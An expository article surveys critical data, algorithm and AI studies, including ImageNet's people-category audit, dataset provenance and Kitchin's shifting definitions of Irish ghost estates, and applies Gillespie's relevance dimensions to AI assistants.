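# Critical Data Studies and Critical Algorithm Studies: Core Concepts and Their Use in Assessing AI

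## What the two fields are and where they came from

Critical data studies is research on how people and organisations produce, organise, share and use data, and on the power involved in doing so. Critical algorithm studies is research on algorithms as social concerns, drawing mainly on sociology, anthropology, media studies, geography and law. An algorithm is a set of defined steps for turning an input into a desired output. The geographer Rob Kitchin (2025) notes in *Critical Data Studies*, a dictionary of the field, that an algorithm can be a procedure on paper, but the word now usually refers to computer code. Both fields got their names in the mid-2010s, when search engines, social networks and "big data" had become ordinary parts of business and government. Scholars have since applied both fields' questions to artificial intelligence (AI).

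### What "critical" means

For Kitchin, a critical scholar asks how data came about and whose agenda they serve, rather than taking them for granted as neutral measures. This sense of "critical" is narrower than the everyday one, "disapproving", so the names of the two fields can mislead. One of his examples is the social deprivation index, which some governments use to direct money to districts. It combines figures on income, employment, education, health, crime and housing into a single score. A statistician can check whether the figures are right and whether the score tracks hardship. But someone also chose how much each figure should count, and the final score hides that choice. Different weights could move a district up or down the ranking and so decide whether it gets funding. A critical scholar would ask who set the weights, what they wanted the index to do, and which districts would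 have gained under another formula, and might well conclude that the index is a good one.

This approach draws on several traditions. Researchers in science and technology studies (STS) examine how scientists and engineers produce knowledge and machines, and how social conditions affect the result. Critical theory, in Kitchin's broad sense, includes schools such as feminism and political economy, which treat power as part of how knowledge is produced. Media scholars study how broadcasters, publishers and now online platforms select and arrange what the public sees. Critical geographers had already argued over digital mapping software in the 1990s. Critics objected that the maps mostly served the states and companies that made them. Some geographers stopped using the software, while others taught local residents to draw their own maps with it.

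### From big data to critical data studies

In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, wrote that theories of human behaviour had become unnecessary because "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." The researchers danah boyd and Kate Crawford, both then at Microsoft Research, disagreed in *Six Provocations for Big Data*, presented in Oxford in September 2011, and in the journal version, *Critical Questions for Big Data*, published in 2012. They defined Big Data as an interplay of technology, analysis and mythology. By mythology they meant the widespread belief that large datasets yield a higher form of knowledge, with an aura of objectivity. They did not define Big Data by its size, because all the tweets on a given topic count as Big Data but make a smaller dataset than an old census.

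Four of the six provocations concern knowledge and method. Research topics depend partly on the tools available. Twitter and Facebook offered such poor search of old posts that scholars drifted towards studying the present. Cleaning a dataset means deciding what to count, so interpretation starts before the analysis does. Very large datasets also contain coincidental correlations, such as a strong one between the S&P 500 stock index and butter production in Bangladesh. A skewed sample remains skewed however large it is. Twitter accounts do not match people one to one, because some people hold several accounts and some accounts are automated. Most researchers could reach only about 10 per cent of public tweets, or 1 per cent, without knowing how the company had drawn either sample. Data also lose meaning out of context. Phone records may show that a worker spends more time with colleagues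 than with a spouse, but that does not mean the colleagues are more important to the worker.

The other two concern ethics and access. In 2006 a Harvard-based group began gathering the Facebook profiles of 1,700 students without their knowledge, and later released the data as anonymous. Other researchers quickly found they could de-anonymize parts of it. Access was the more lasting problem. A sociologist employed by a platform could do work that no outsider could check, and an outsider who needed the platform's permission had a reason to avoid questions the company would dislike. boyd and Crawford described the result as a divide between the Big Data rich and the Big Data poor.

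A trained survey researcher would accept most of the points on method without needing a new field to make them. Iliadis and Russo (2016) report a similar objection in *Critical data studies*, that all research is critical and the label therefore creates a false separation between critical theory and data science. The objection holds for problems of method such as the spurious correlation with Bangladeshi butter production. It has less force against the provocation about access, because better sampling does not change who owns the data or who may check the results.

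The name itself came from two geographers, Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher, who in May 2014 published *What does a critical data studies look like and why do we care?* on the website *Society and Space*. Existing criticism of big data struck them as clever but piecemeal, and they offered seven provocations towards something more systematic:

1. Big data has a history. Nineteenth-century statistical mapping and, later, targeted marketing prepared the ground for it.
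2. Technology is never as neutral as it appears. Critics who ask only how well big data predicts have already accepted its terms.
3. Big data does not determine the form of society. People repurpose a technology or resist it, for instance by faking their location.
4. Data are never raw. Three "likes" on one Facebook post may express strong agreement, sarcasm and pity, and the dataset records three likes.
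5. Big isn't everything. Tweets about a riot after a basketball final can show where and when people posted but not why, and those who do not tweet are missing altogether.
6. Data can serve opposing ends. On the model of "counter-mapping", in which Indigenous groups and social movements draw their own maps, people can produce "counter-data".
7. Geographers are well placed to do this work, because they already combine quantitative and qualitative methods and understand the importance of place.

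Dalton and Thatcher wanted people to ask of any dataset, "Whose data? On what terms? To what ends?" They also borrowed questions from the British politician Tony Benn, who asked the powerful where their power came from, in whose interests they used it, and how the rest of us could get rid of them. Their sixth provocation matters most for the meaning of "critical". They argued that rejecting big data outright because of its ties to surveillance and profit would mean giving up its uses for everyone else.

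The field grew quickly. In the same year, Kitchin and Tracey Lauriault proposed that it should study "data assemblages", meaning everything that shapes a body of data, from finance to law. A dedicated journal, *Big Data & Society*, also began that year. By 2025 Kitchin could count thousands of papers, and his dictionary had 413 terms. He concedes that many of the concepts are still at an early stage and lack a strong empirical basis, so a term's popularity in this literature is poor evidence that anyone has tested it.

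### A reading list on algorithms

Critical algorithm studies got a reading list rather than a manifesto like the one for critical data studies. Tarleton Gillespie, a media scholar, and Nick Seaver, an anthropologist, began the list in 2015 and last updated it in December 2016. It was hosted on the website of the Social Media Collective, a Microsoft research group whose members boyd and Crawford had thanked in their 2012 paper, so the two fields shared people from early on. Work on algorithms was appearing so fast, and in so many disciplines, that authors often did not know of one another, and the compilers hoped to save newcomers from repeating existing work. They left out the literature on big data and most writing by computer scientists.

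The list begins with overviews, then sorts the literature by what its authors argue. One large group covers the effects of particular algorithms: built-in values and biases that lead to social sorting or discrimination, the loss of human judgement and context when organisations automate, and questions of accountability and policy. A second covers how algorithms fit with and advance particular ideologies. Entries in a third treat algorithms as complex technical assemblages that researchers have to map. A fourth covers the engineers who design and maintain algorithms and the users who work and live with them, often with their own ideas of how the algorithms function. The last group covers methods.

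The concerns in Gillespie and Seaver's list are much older than the field's name. The list goes back to a 1980 article on "automating bias" and includes Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's "Bias in Computer Systems" from 1996. Many of the headings are conclusions, and a scholar who doubted that algorithms have embedded values would have had trouble finding one that fit. Gillespie and Seaver called their scheme a provisional first pass, and it is fairer to read it as a record of what scholars in the field were claiming by 2016 than as a finding about algorithms.

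### A few technical terms

At that point, scholars of data could start with the dataset and scholars of algorithms with the procedure. Machine learning makes this division hard to maintain because training produces the procedure from the data.

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Rather than setting the weights by hand, developers run examples (text, images, sound), called training data, through the model, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Chatbot makers usually add human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they preferred. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. Deployment means putting a model to use outside the laboratory. According to the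 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. The report also puts the cost of the data, labour and computing power for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can build one.

The model is also only one part of what a user interacts with. Offert and Dhaliwal (2024) begin *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* by asking what exactly is wrong when ChatGPT gives a false answer, and then a different answer to the same question. The fault might lie in the model behind ChatGPT, its training data, the instructions the company adds to every conversation, or the interface.

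### Critical AI studies

Such puzzles belong to critical AI studies, a newer field that applies the older questions to machine learning and generative AI. Its usual point of reference is "Critical AI: A Field in Formation" (Raley and Rhee, 2023), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *American Literature*. It opens with an artwork by Anna Ridler, who took thousands of photographs of tulips in the Netherlands over three months, labelled each by hand ("dead", "some stripes") and exhibited the collection before using it to train an image generator. Her labels are visibly one person's judgements. Anonymous online workers labelled ImageNet, the huge image collection on which much of modern machine vision is built, and it is easy to forget that those labels are also people's judgements.

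Raley and Rhee treat AI as a combination of technical arrangements and social practices, and also as an idea and an ideology. They think critical work on AI should cross disciplines and stay close to the technology itself. This requires enough technical literacy to follow code, and an understanding of AI's economics and history. Their agenda covers the history of AI, the changing category of the human, the ways AI systems classify the world, art, rhetoric, and the problem of interpreting what a model does. They wrote before ChatGPT appeared and took account of events only up to August 2022.

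They draw on the two older fields, as their sources show. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, which Gillespie and Seaver had listed as forthcoming, appears among the central works on discrimination. Crawford, who had raised critical questions about big data in 2012, is cited for a 2021 book on AI's industries, labour and environmental harms.

Three years later scholars were still arguing over what the field covers. On 9 September 2026, at the conference of the European Association for the Study of Science and Technology, Schjøtt, Thylstrup and Ravn convened a panel on what is "critical", and what is "AI", in critical AI studies. The second question draws on a complaint by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023), that people on all sides of AI controversies take for granted that AI is a thing. One group of panellists proposed "decentering"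 AI. They kept losing sight of AI during their fieldwork, and their study of the data work behind models led them to older systems of labour exploitation.

By contrast, the University of California's Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning, in Santa Barbara, asked in its *Call for Contributions* how scholars could explain the politics of AI from its specific features as a media technology, without reducing the subject to a general critique of racial capitalism. The call was for a conference titled "Critical AI Studies?", planned for 9 and 10 October 2026. The two camps disagree about whether machine learning has properties of its own that change who holds power, or mainly extends existing arrangements. If it has such properties, critics need to learn the techniques; otherwise, labour historians and geographers already have most of the tools they need. Others would rather build. In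 *critical AI practices*, Gray (2026) announced a session for 26 June at King's College London on the computer scientist Philip Agre's idea of combining technical work with reflection on it. Scholars also disagree about method, and Offert and Dhaliwal think the field has no shared one.

### What the fields hold in common

Despite this disagreement, these scholars share three claims. The oldest is that people make data rather than simply finding them. boyd and Crawford took as a motto Geoffrey Bowker's remark that raw data is "both an oxymoron and a bad idea", and Kitchin has an entry for "cooked data". Neither phrase means that data are false. An instrument's settings affect how accurate its readings are, and even an accurate reading depends on settings that somebody chose.

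Critical algorithm studies treats algorithms as sociotechnical, meaning that what they do depends on the people, organisations, rules and practices around them as well as on the code. Kitchin describes how an algorithm in use works among hundreds of others, how engineers keep patching it, and how its results differ with circumstances. If he is right, even full access to the code, which companies rarely grant, would not be enough for an outsider to work out how a system affects the people subject to it.

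The remaining claim is that AI depends on infrastructure, in the sociologist Susan Leigh Star's sense of shared arrangements that usually go unnoticed while they work. Another paper on Schjøtt and colleagues' panel provides some evidence for this from 229 AI projects in the Danish public sector. The procurement documents pointed to a varied set of Danish IT companies and public–private partnerships, but tracing the cloud services, models and software libraries inside the systems showed that global platform corporations were, in effect, subcontractors to the Danish state.

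## How data are made: assemblages, categories and training sets

The essay collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* takes its title from a remark by Geoffrey Bowker. In its introduction, Gitelman and Jackson (2013) argue, like boyd and Crawford, that interpretation starts before analysis. They compare data to photographs, in which light makes the image without an artist's help but the photographer chooses where to stand and where to point the camera.

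A photograph can still show truthfully what stood in front of the lens, and Gitelman and Jackson add that they do not think objectivity is bad or mythical. One chapter in the book is about astronomers who wanted to calculate a slow change in the moon's motion. They got their data by studying classical authors' accounts of solar eclipses and judging which to trust. They used literary and historical judgement to produce data about a physical quantity that does not depend on anyone's reading of the classics.

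The same holds for more ordinary statistics. An official unemployment rate usually leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. With a good sample, a statistics office can closely estimate the number of people who are unemployed under that rule. Kitchin defines accuracy as the closeness of measurements to their true value, and notes that calibration can improve it. A critic who wants the office to count discouraged workers disagrees with the definition, so better sampling would not answer the objection. If the office did change the definition, that would not show that the old figures were wrong under the old one.

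Gitelman and Jackson doubt that anyone could disagree with their title, "Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron. That is also its weakness, since we learn little about any particular dataset from a claim nobody disputes. The claim becomes informative when someone shows which choices went into the data and what other choices would have changed.

### The data assemblage

In *Toward Critical Data Studies*, Kitchin and Lauriault divide a data assemblage, meaning everything that shapes a body of data, into eleven "apparatuses" to examine. The idea resembles the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of how institutions, laws, buildings and scientific statements combine to sustain the exercise of power.

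Kitchin and Lauriault's main example of a data assemblage is a census. It rests on a realist philosophy, roughly the view that there is a population out there to count. Many groups bargain over the questions, and people regularly argue over the cost. Laws govern how officials run the census and report it. A large workforce carries it out using many kinds of materials, and the results feed into other uses and secondary markets. Pressure at any of these points can change the numbers. Campaigners in Britain have tried to prevent an undercount of Irish people, and others in New Zealand wanted officials to accept "New Zealander" as an ethnicity in place of "New Zealand European". Germans organised census boycotts in the 1980s, some people elsewhere gave their religion as Jedi, and Canada cancelled its long-form census in 2011. Kitchin and Lauriault also include Ian Hacking's looping effect, in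 which people change in response to the categories others put them in.

The text on which developers train a language model has an assemblage too, and all eleven headings apply to it.

| Apparatus | In a language model's training corpus |
|---|---|
| Systems of thought | The belief that a model can learn language, and much else, by predicting text, and that more text makes a better model |
| Forms of knowledge | Papers, code and forum posts through which engineers share recipes for cleaning web pages |
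| Finance | Investment in AI companies; donations to Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose archive of the web many developers use |
| Political economy | Government policy towards the AI industry; public opinion about companies that copy from the web |
| Governmentalities and legalities | Copyright and privacy law, licences, file formats, and the files in which website owners ask crawlers to stay away |
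| Materialities and infrastructures | Crawlers (programs that copy web pages), storage, servers and networks |
| Practices | Removing duplicates, filtering out pages that engineers consider poor or offensive, deciding how much of each source to use |
| Organisations and institutions | AI companies, Common Crawl, Wikipedia, publishers, universities |
| Subjectivities and communities | The people who wrote the text, the engineers who select from it, the users of the finished model |
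| Places | Offices, data centres, and the homes of people who label text online |
| Marketplace | Deals in which publishers and platforms license their text; firms that sell labelled or machine-written data |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3 in enough detail to show what the row on practices can include. The team began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, using a classifier they had trained to favour pages resembling collections they already trusted. One of those collections consisted of pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit with a score of at least three, so Reddit users' votes helped to decide what counted as good writing. The team also drew on Wikipedia about five times as often as its size warranted. These decisions may well have been sensible, but nobody could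 recover them from the model's test scores.

The list helps researchers decide where to look more than it helps them judge what matters. Almost anything connected with a dataset fits under one of the headings, so the concept rules out very little. Researchers cannot use it to determine whether the Reddit votes changed GPT-3 more than copyright law did. An engineer could partly answer that question by training two models on differently filtered text and comparing them. Kitchin and Lauriault left such questions open. They called for interviews, ethnographies and case studies, and said that scholars had barely begun this work.

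### How categories settle disputes

Most datasets sort things into categories, and the critical literature has an older, more detailed account of classification to draw on. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) define a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. Ideally, the system follows consistent principles, its boxes do not overlap, and there is a box for everything. None of the working systems they examined met all three conditions.

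Their longest example is the *International Classification of Diseases*, which public health officials have revised roughly every ten years since the 1890s so that countries can compare causes of death. Using it requires answers to some questions that are not medical. For example, people disagree deeply about when a human life begins, and the answer affects whether a death is counted as an infant death, as a stillbirth or not at all. A statistical committee had to set the point using criteria such as the number of breaths attempted and the weight of the fetus or infant. With a rule like that, a clerk can code a death without taking part in the argument. People still disagree, but readers of the mortality tables see only a number, and few people read the coding manual that contains the rule.

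Other technical-looking entries involve just as much judgement. By 1930 the classification counted an adult's death from starvation as a misfortune and a child's as homicide. Some cultures accept spirit possession as a cause of death, and the classification can record such a death under "non-existent disease".

Bowker and Star also describe plain errors. Where families can read the death certificate, a doctor may write heart failure instead of syphilis, or stroke instead of suicide. An investigator with access to the body or the medical notes could show that such an entry is false, but that evidence could not show that the committee chose the wrong number of breaths. Critics of data often conflate these two kinds of complaint, although false entries call for better reporting and disputed categories call for an argument about what the category should be.

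They write that every category favours some point of view and silences another. They regard this as inescapable and dangerous, but not bad in itself. Under apartheid, South African officials sorted everyone into four racial groups, which determined where people could live, work and study. More than 100,000 people appealed against their classification, mostly without success. People usually notice that somebody chose the categories they use only when cases like these arise.

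### How ImageNet turned nouns into labels for people

Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2021) apply this account to machine learning in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, using ImageNet as their case. As researchers come to rely on a dataset, they forget the circumstances in which it was made and start to treat it as a neutral scientific instrument. Researchers who announce new datasets often publish little about how the contents were chosen and labelled, and textbooks contain hardly any guidance on building a dataset.

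Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet as a junior professor at Princeton. Senior colleagues told her it was too ambitious, and federal funders turned her down. ImageNet grew to more than 14 million images in 21,841 categories, while its main predecessor had fewer than 20,000 images in 20 categories. In 2012 a team from Toronto won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin with a neural network, and many researchers date the present era of AI from that result.

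The ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet, a database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton had been building since 1985. WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges these in a hierarchy (a coffee table is a table, a table is furniture). The team took nouns from WordNet and searched for pictures of each one on several search engines, in several languages. Only about one in ten results was right, so the team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a concept, its definition and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on the pictures that contained the concept. The team added a picture to ImageNet if enough workers agreed on it.

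This procedure is reasonable for a concept such as "Burmese cat". But WordNet records how English speakers use words, so it includes many nouns that people use to judge one another. ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people. In 2009 the team removed those whose WordNet definitions contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many insults carried no warning. Other categories, such as "debtor", were inoffensive but described something a photograph cannot show.

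ImageNet still ended up with pictures for these words. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), written by a team that included three of ImageNet's makers, explains how. A search engine returns the most distinctive pictures for a word, and people tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. Searches for "Bahamian" returned people in traditional costume, and workers could easily agree that those pictures matched the word. The dataset could therefore depict Bahamians this way even if nobody involved believed that they normally dress like that.

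### Crawford and Paglen's critique

In September 2019 Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay about ImageNet's categories, to accompany an exhibition in Milan. The essay examines three layers, from the hierarchy at the top, through the individual categories, to the labelled pictures at the bottom. The hierarchy placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which was itself under "sensualist". The individual categories included separate ones for assistant professors and associate professors, a difference in rank that a person's face doesn't show. Among the pictures, a child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labelled a "snob".

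From these examples they conclude that anyone who trains a system on such labels assumes that the concepts are stable, that each has some visual essence, and that a person's character or standing shows in a photograph. They compare the last assumption to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. They also argue that there is no neutral position from which to build a training set, so deleting offensive terms or balancing groups by skin colour offers no easy repair.

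Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on ImageNet's people categories alone and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*, where visitors could upload a portrait and see which label the model assigned. The site proved beyond doubt what was in the labels. It is weaker evidence that the labels caused harm in use, because most researchers used ImageNet to recognise objects, and Crawford and Paglen had to build the system themselves.

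The general conclusion also goes further than the examples. Crawford and Paglen allow that a category like "apple" might seem fairly uncontroversial, and it is not obvious why it should share the faults of "snob". The computer scientist Michael Lyons objected on other grounds in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020). He found serious flaws in their account of training sets and accused them of contradicting themselves over consent to the use of people's faces. He had a stake in the matter because he co-authored JAFFE, a 1998 collection of posed facial expressions that Crawford and Paglen also criticise.

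### The makers' audit and reply

Yang and colleagues reviewed the people categories in two steps. First, twelve graduate students flagged every label that was offensive or might offend if wrongly applied to someone, such as a religion. Online workers then rated the remaining 1,239 labels on "imageability", how easily a word calls up a mental image, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The median score was 2.60; "hobbyist" scored 1.20 and "skier" 4.50. The team set the threshold at 4.

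| Result of the audit | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (offensive or sensitive) | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but not imageable | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and imageable | 158 | 133,697 |
| All people categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

So by the makers' own standards, about 94 per cent of the categories were unfit for training. In March 2021 the project announced that it had removed the rejected categories from the full dataset. ImageNet (2021) reports that 2,702 were removed, although the audit's figures add up to 2,674.

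The audit also made some of the critics' philosophical claims testable. Yang and colleagues trained an image classifier on 143 of the safe categories, with 1,000 pictures of each. It was right 63.8 per cent of the time on the imageable categories and 53.0 per cent on the rest. Accuracy correlated only weakly with imageability (0.23). For example, "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored only 2.5 for imageability, yet the classifier recognised it with 89 per cent accuracy. Many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts and no person. High accuracy on a category therefore does not prove that the model has learned what the label means, or that the label refers to anything visible.

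Wired (2019) reports that the makers responded to the criticism by blaming the size of the job, in which 50,000 workers had looked at 160 million candidate images. They added that researchers used few of the pictures of people, since most worked with the competition's 1,000 categories. Only three of those describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). Crawford and Paglen had written, wrongly, that the competition left people out entirely, but the makers' point about use is fair. Their point about size is less persuasive. Nobody could have checked 14 million images by hand, but a dozen students read through 2,832 labels, and someone could have done that in 2009.

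Sources disagree about who deserves credit for the clean-up. The Art Newspaper (2019) linked it to the art project. The makers, in an account that Yang and colleagues posted two days before the date on the essay, say they alone initiated the work, began it on 1 September 2018 and disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. Those dates rule out the essay as the trigger. Earlier influence from Crawford and Paglen is harder to rule out, because they had by then been studying training sets for two years, and they thank one of the makers, Olga Russakovsky, in their acknowledgements.

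### What the clean-up left

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that by "safe" they meant only that a label was not offensive, and that it might still be impossible, useless or unethical to infer the label from a picture. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0 for imageability, presumably because people with daughters can picture them easily, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. The method measured how easily people can picture what a word describes, but what mattered was whether a picture can show that the word applies.

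Five years after the essay, Crawford returned to the subject with Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024). They found that the 158 remaining labels included relational ones such as "friend" and "stranger", although a photograph cannot show whose friend someone is. All the pictures under "rapper" were of Black men. They also found 25,593 images from the deleted categories still in the dataset, because many pictures had more than one label. For example, some pictures labelled "lover" remained under "bosom".

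Their most telling result is that only one of the 65 models they looked up in a large public library of image models had used the cleaned version, although 20 dated from after its release. Of the others, which together with this one covered 14 types of model, 24 used the 2011 original, which the ImageNet website no longer offered, 38 used in-house versions made by Google or Microsoft that kept the old categories, and two used a smaller version made by other researchers. The Google version alone accounts for 32 models, so the habits of a few organisations weigh heavily in these figures. Engineers also often use such models as a starting point for other tasks and never see the original labels. Neither paper measured whether the deleted categories have harmful effects in those later systems, and Luccioni and Crawford say they cannot tell how many commercial products are affected.

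Consent is the largest issue the makers' reply left open. They had gathered people's photographs from the web without asking, and auditing the labels does not address that. They later produced a version of the 1,000-category set with its 562,626 faces blurred. Most of the faces belonged to people who happened to be in pictures of something else, and blurring them reduced accuracy very little. Luccioni and Crawford still found thousands of identifiable people, including children, in the full dataset.

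Deleting a dataset creates problems of its own, as Crawford and Paglen pointed out. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, many of whom did not know they were in it. Copies were already in circulation, and the withdrawal made it harder for outsiders to find out what systems trained on the collection had learned. Crawford and Paglen left to future work the question of how to protect people's privacy while keeping such datasets available to researchers for the sake of accountability.

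### Careless data work and a few popular datasets

*"Everyone Wants to Do the Model Work, Not the Data Work"* (Sambasivan et al., 2021) draws on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and several countries in East and West Africa, who worked on systems for high-stakes fields such as health and farming. The interviews give a broader picture of how developers treat data than a single notorious dataset can. The study's central term is the "data cascade", a series of harmful effects that begins with a problem in the data and is noticed much later. A team might train a model on clean images and discover only after deployment that dust on a camera lens causes errors.

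Of the 53 practitioners interviewed, 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45 per cent had experienced two or more in a single project. These are recollections from a small group who worked in difficult conditions, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole industry. The interviews are better evidence of what causes cascades. Practitioners described a profession that rewards new models and treats careful data collection as drudgery. Denton and colleagues report the same of academic publishing, where reviewers tend to undervalue papers that present only a dataset.

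If few people want to make datasets, many will reuse existing ones. Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and two colleagues examined five years of papers on Papers With Code, a website that collected machine learning research along with its software and data. According to Communications of the ACM, they found that only eight datasets, including ImageNet, each appeared more than 500 times, while most appeared in fewer than 10 papers. Using the same data makes methods much easier to compare, but it also means that a mistake in one popular dataset can affect hundreds of papers. The counts don't measure how far any particular error has spread.

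### Tracing web-scale and synthetic data

Both studies describe the field as it was around 2020, when a typical researcher downloaded a public dataset with a name and an accompanying paper. Developers of large language models now assemble their own corpora from the web, licensed archives and text generated by other models, and they seldom publish them. Critics could browse ImageNet's category labels, but with a private corpus they first have to establish what it contains and where it came from (its provenance).

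Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, tried to do this for the part of the field that is still public. They traced nearly 4,000 datasets, released between 1990 and 2024, back to their sources. Since 2019, web crawls, social media platforms such as YouTube, and synthetic data (data generated by a model) have overtaken all other sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets carried a restrictive licence, but more than 80 per cent of the source material in widely used collections carried restrictions on commercial use. These terms were lost as the data were repackaged, so a developer who reads only the final dataset's licence could breach them in good faith.

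Synthetic text adds another step to a dataset's history. A model trained on an earlier corpus generates the text, and somebody writes the prompts and decides which outputs to keep. If the earlier corpus is secret, researchers can trace the text back only as far as the model's name.

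## What counts as an algorithm and how researchers study one

Data usually affect people through a procedure that ranks, sorts or predicts. Computer scientists and social researchers both call this procedure an algorithm, but they disagree about how much the word covers. The definition a researcher uses determines what they look for.

### Logic plus control

For a computer scientist, an algorithm is a procedure that follows exact steps and comes to an end. In 1979 Robert Kowalski condensed the idea into a formula, "algorithm = logic + control". Kitchin (2014) explains in *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms* that the logic is what has to be done and the control is the strategy for doing it. If the task is to find a name in an alphabetical list of 1,000, the logic is "return the entry that matches". One strategy is to read from the top, which can take 1,000 comparisons. Another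 is to open the list in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes about ten. Programmers can improve the control without changing the logic, and they can write either version in any programming language.

This definition leaves out who wanted the name found and what happens afterwards to the person named. For some purposes that is a strength, since a mathematician can prove that one procedure is faster than another whatever people use them for. Kitchin finds the definition too narrow for anyone interested in what algorithms do to people. Programmers translate a problem into rules and then the rules into code, and computer scientists tend to present both steps as purely technical. The first step is trivial for Pythagoras's theorem, which is already a formula. Most problems in government and business don't come as formulas, so somebody has to define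 them. Under the sociotechnical definition, an account of the algorithm has to include those decisions, along with the data, laws, budgets and staff around them.

### Counting Ireland's ghost estates

Kitchin's main example comes from his own work. When Ireland's property market collapsed after 2008, it left housing developments empty or half built, and people called them ghost estates. His institute at Maynooth wanted to count them. It had access to a database showing which of the country's properties were unoccupied or under construction, but there was no standard formula for a ghost estate. A programmer needs at least two thresholds: the minimum number of houses in an estate (say 5, 10 or 20) and the minimum share of them that must be empty or unfinished (say 10, 20 or 50 per cent).

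Six invented estates have 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 60 houses, of which 4, 5, 6, 2, 6 and 36 respectively are empty. With a minimum size of 5 houses and a vacancy threshold of 10 per cent, five of the six are ghost estates. Raising the threshold to 50 per cent leaves three, and raising the minimum size to 20 as well leaves one. The count also depends on the wording of the threshold. The estate with 6 of its 12 houses empty qualifies under "50 per cent or more" but not under "over 50 per cent", and the institute's own publications use both phrases.

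The team settled on thresholds of 10 houses and 50 per cent for a ghost estate. It began with 25 per cent, moved to 30 after looking at a first map, and went to 50 before a live television debate in January 2010. Property interests had been attacking the parameters behind its other figures, and the team thought nobody could easily deny that a half-empty estate was a ghost estate. The choice of 50 per cent therefore depended a good deal on the objections the researchers expected.

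The government used a looser rule. According to Kitchin (2020), in *Ghost Estates*, its May 2010 survey covered developments of two or more homes with unfinished works, and estates completed since 2007 in which at least 10 per cent of the homes were empty. The survey found 2,846, more than four times the institute's 620. The October 2011 survey makes the effect of different rules easier to compare, because Kitchin, O'Callaghan and Gleeson (2012), in *Unfinished estates in Post-Celtic Tiger Ireland*, give its totals under three of them.

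| Rule applied to the 2011 survey | Estates |
|---|---|
| Two or more homes, with works unfinished or at least 10 per cent of newer homes empty | 2,876 |
| Building work still outstanding | 2,066 |
| Ten or more homes, at least half of them empty or under construction | 777 |

All three totals come from the same inspections, so the rule accounts for the whole difference. The gap between 620 and 777 has other causes. The rule was nearly the same for both, but 620 comes from a commercial address database and 777 from site inspections almost two years later. Maynooth University's *Ghost estates in Ireland*, which puts the earlier count at 621, also mentions a third condition, that the houses were built after 2005.

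In its next survey, the government stopped counting estates whose only problem was empty homes, and the official total fell by 1,106 to 1,770. The Irish Times' *Where are our ghost estates?* attributes the fall mainly to the new definition. The 2011 figures support this, since leaving out estates with no outstanding work would by itself have lowered the total by about 810.

People can also argue over numbers that describe different things. *Counting Vacant Houses (And Their Cost)* (O'Connor, 2010) compared three totals for empty homes: 302,625 from the institute, 100,000 to 140,000 from the housing minister, and 40,000 from the construction industry. O'Connor called the disparity madness. But the institute had counted all vacant homes, while the minister's figure covered only oversupply, the homes beyond those that stand empty in any normal market. Kitchin starts from the 230,056 vacant homes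 in the 2011 census, excluding holiday homes, and calculates that about 110,000 of them were surplus.

As with the unemployment rate, the choice of rule does not make the count arbitrary. Anyone with the database can check whether the program applied the rule correctly, and the institute's team visited some of the estates to check in person.

### Gillespie's six dimensions and an AI assistant

Search engines and social media feeds affect which arguments people come across. In *The Relevance of Algorithms*, Gillespie proposed six things to examine in the algorithms that select what is relevant to the public. He wrote before chatbots were in wide use, so applying his scheme to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a fair test of how well it still works.

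He begins with *patterns of inclusion*, the choices about what enters an index and what stays out. For an assistant, these choices apply to both its training data and the web pages it can look up while composing an answer, and a publisher who blocks crawlers may be missing from both. *Cycles of anticipation* are a provider's attempts to know and predict its users. Assistants that store details from earlier conversations are a good example, and people tell them things they would be unlikely to type into a search box. The *evaluation of relevance* concerns the criteria for a good result and how hidden they are. In an assistant, those criteria come partly from the people who rated answers during training. They are also harder to notice because an assistant usually gives one answer, where a search engine shows several results.

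Gillespie uses *the promise of algorithmic objectivity* to describe how a system is presented as impartial because it is technical. This only partly fits AI assistants, since an assistant's even tone may suggest neutrality, but its maker usually displays a warning nearby that it makes mistakes. *Entanglement with practice* covers the ways people adapt to an algorithm, which they often do with assistants. Users swap advice on how to word a request, and marketing firms rewrite web pages in the hope that assistants will cite them.

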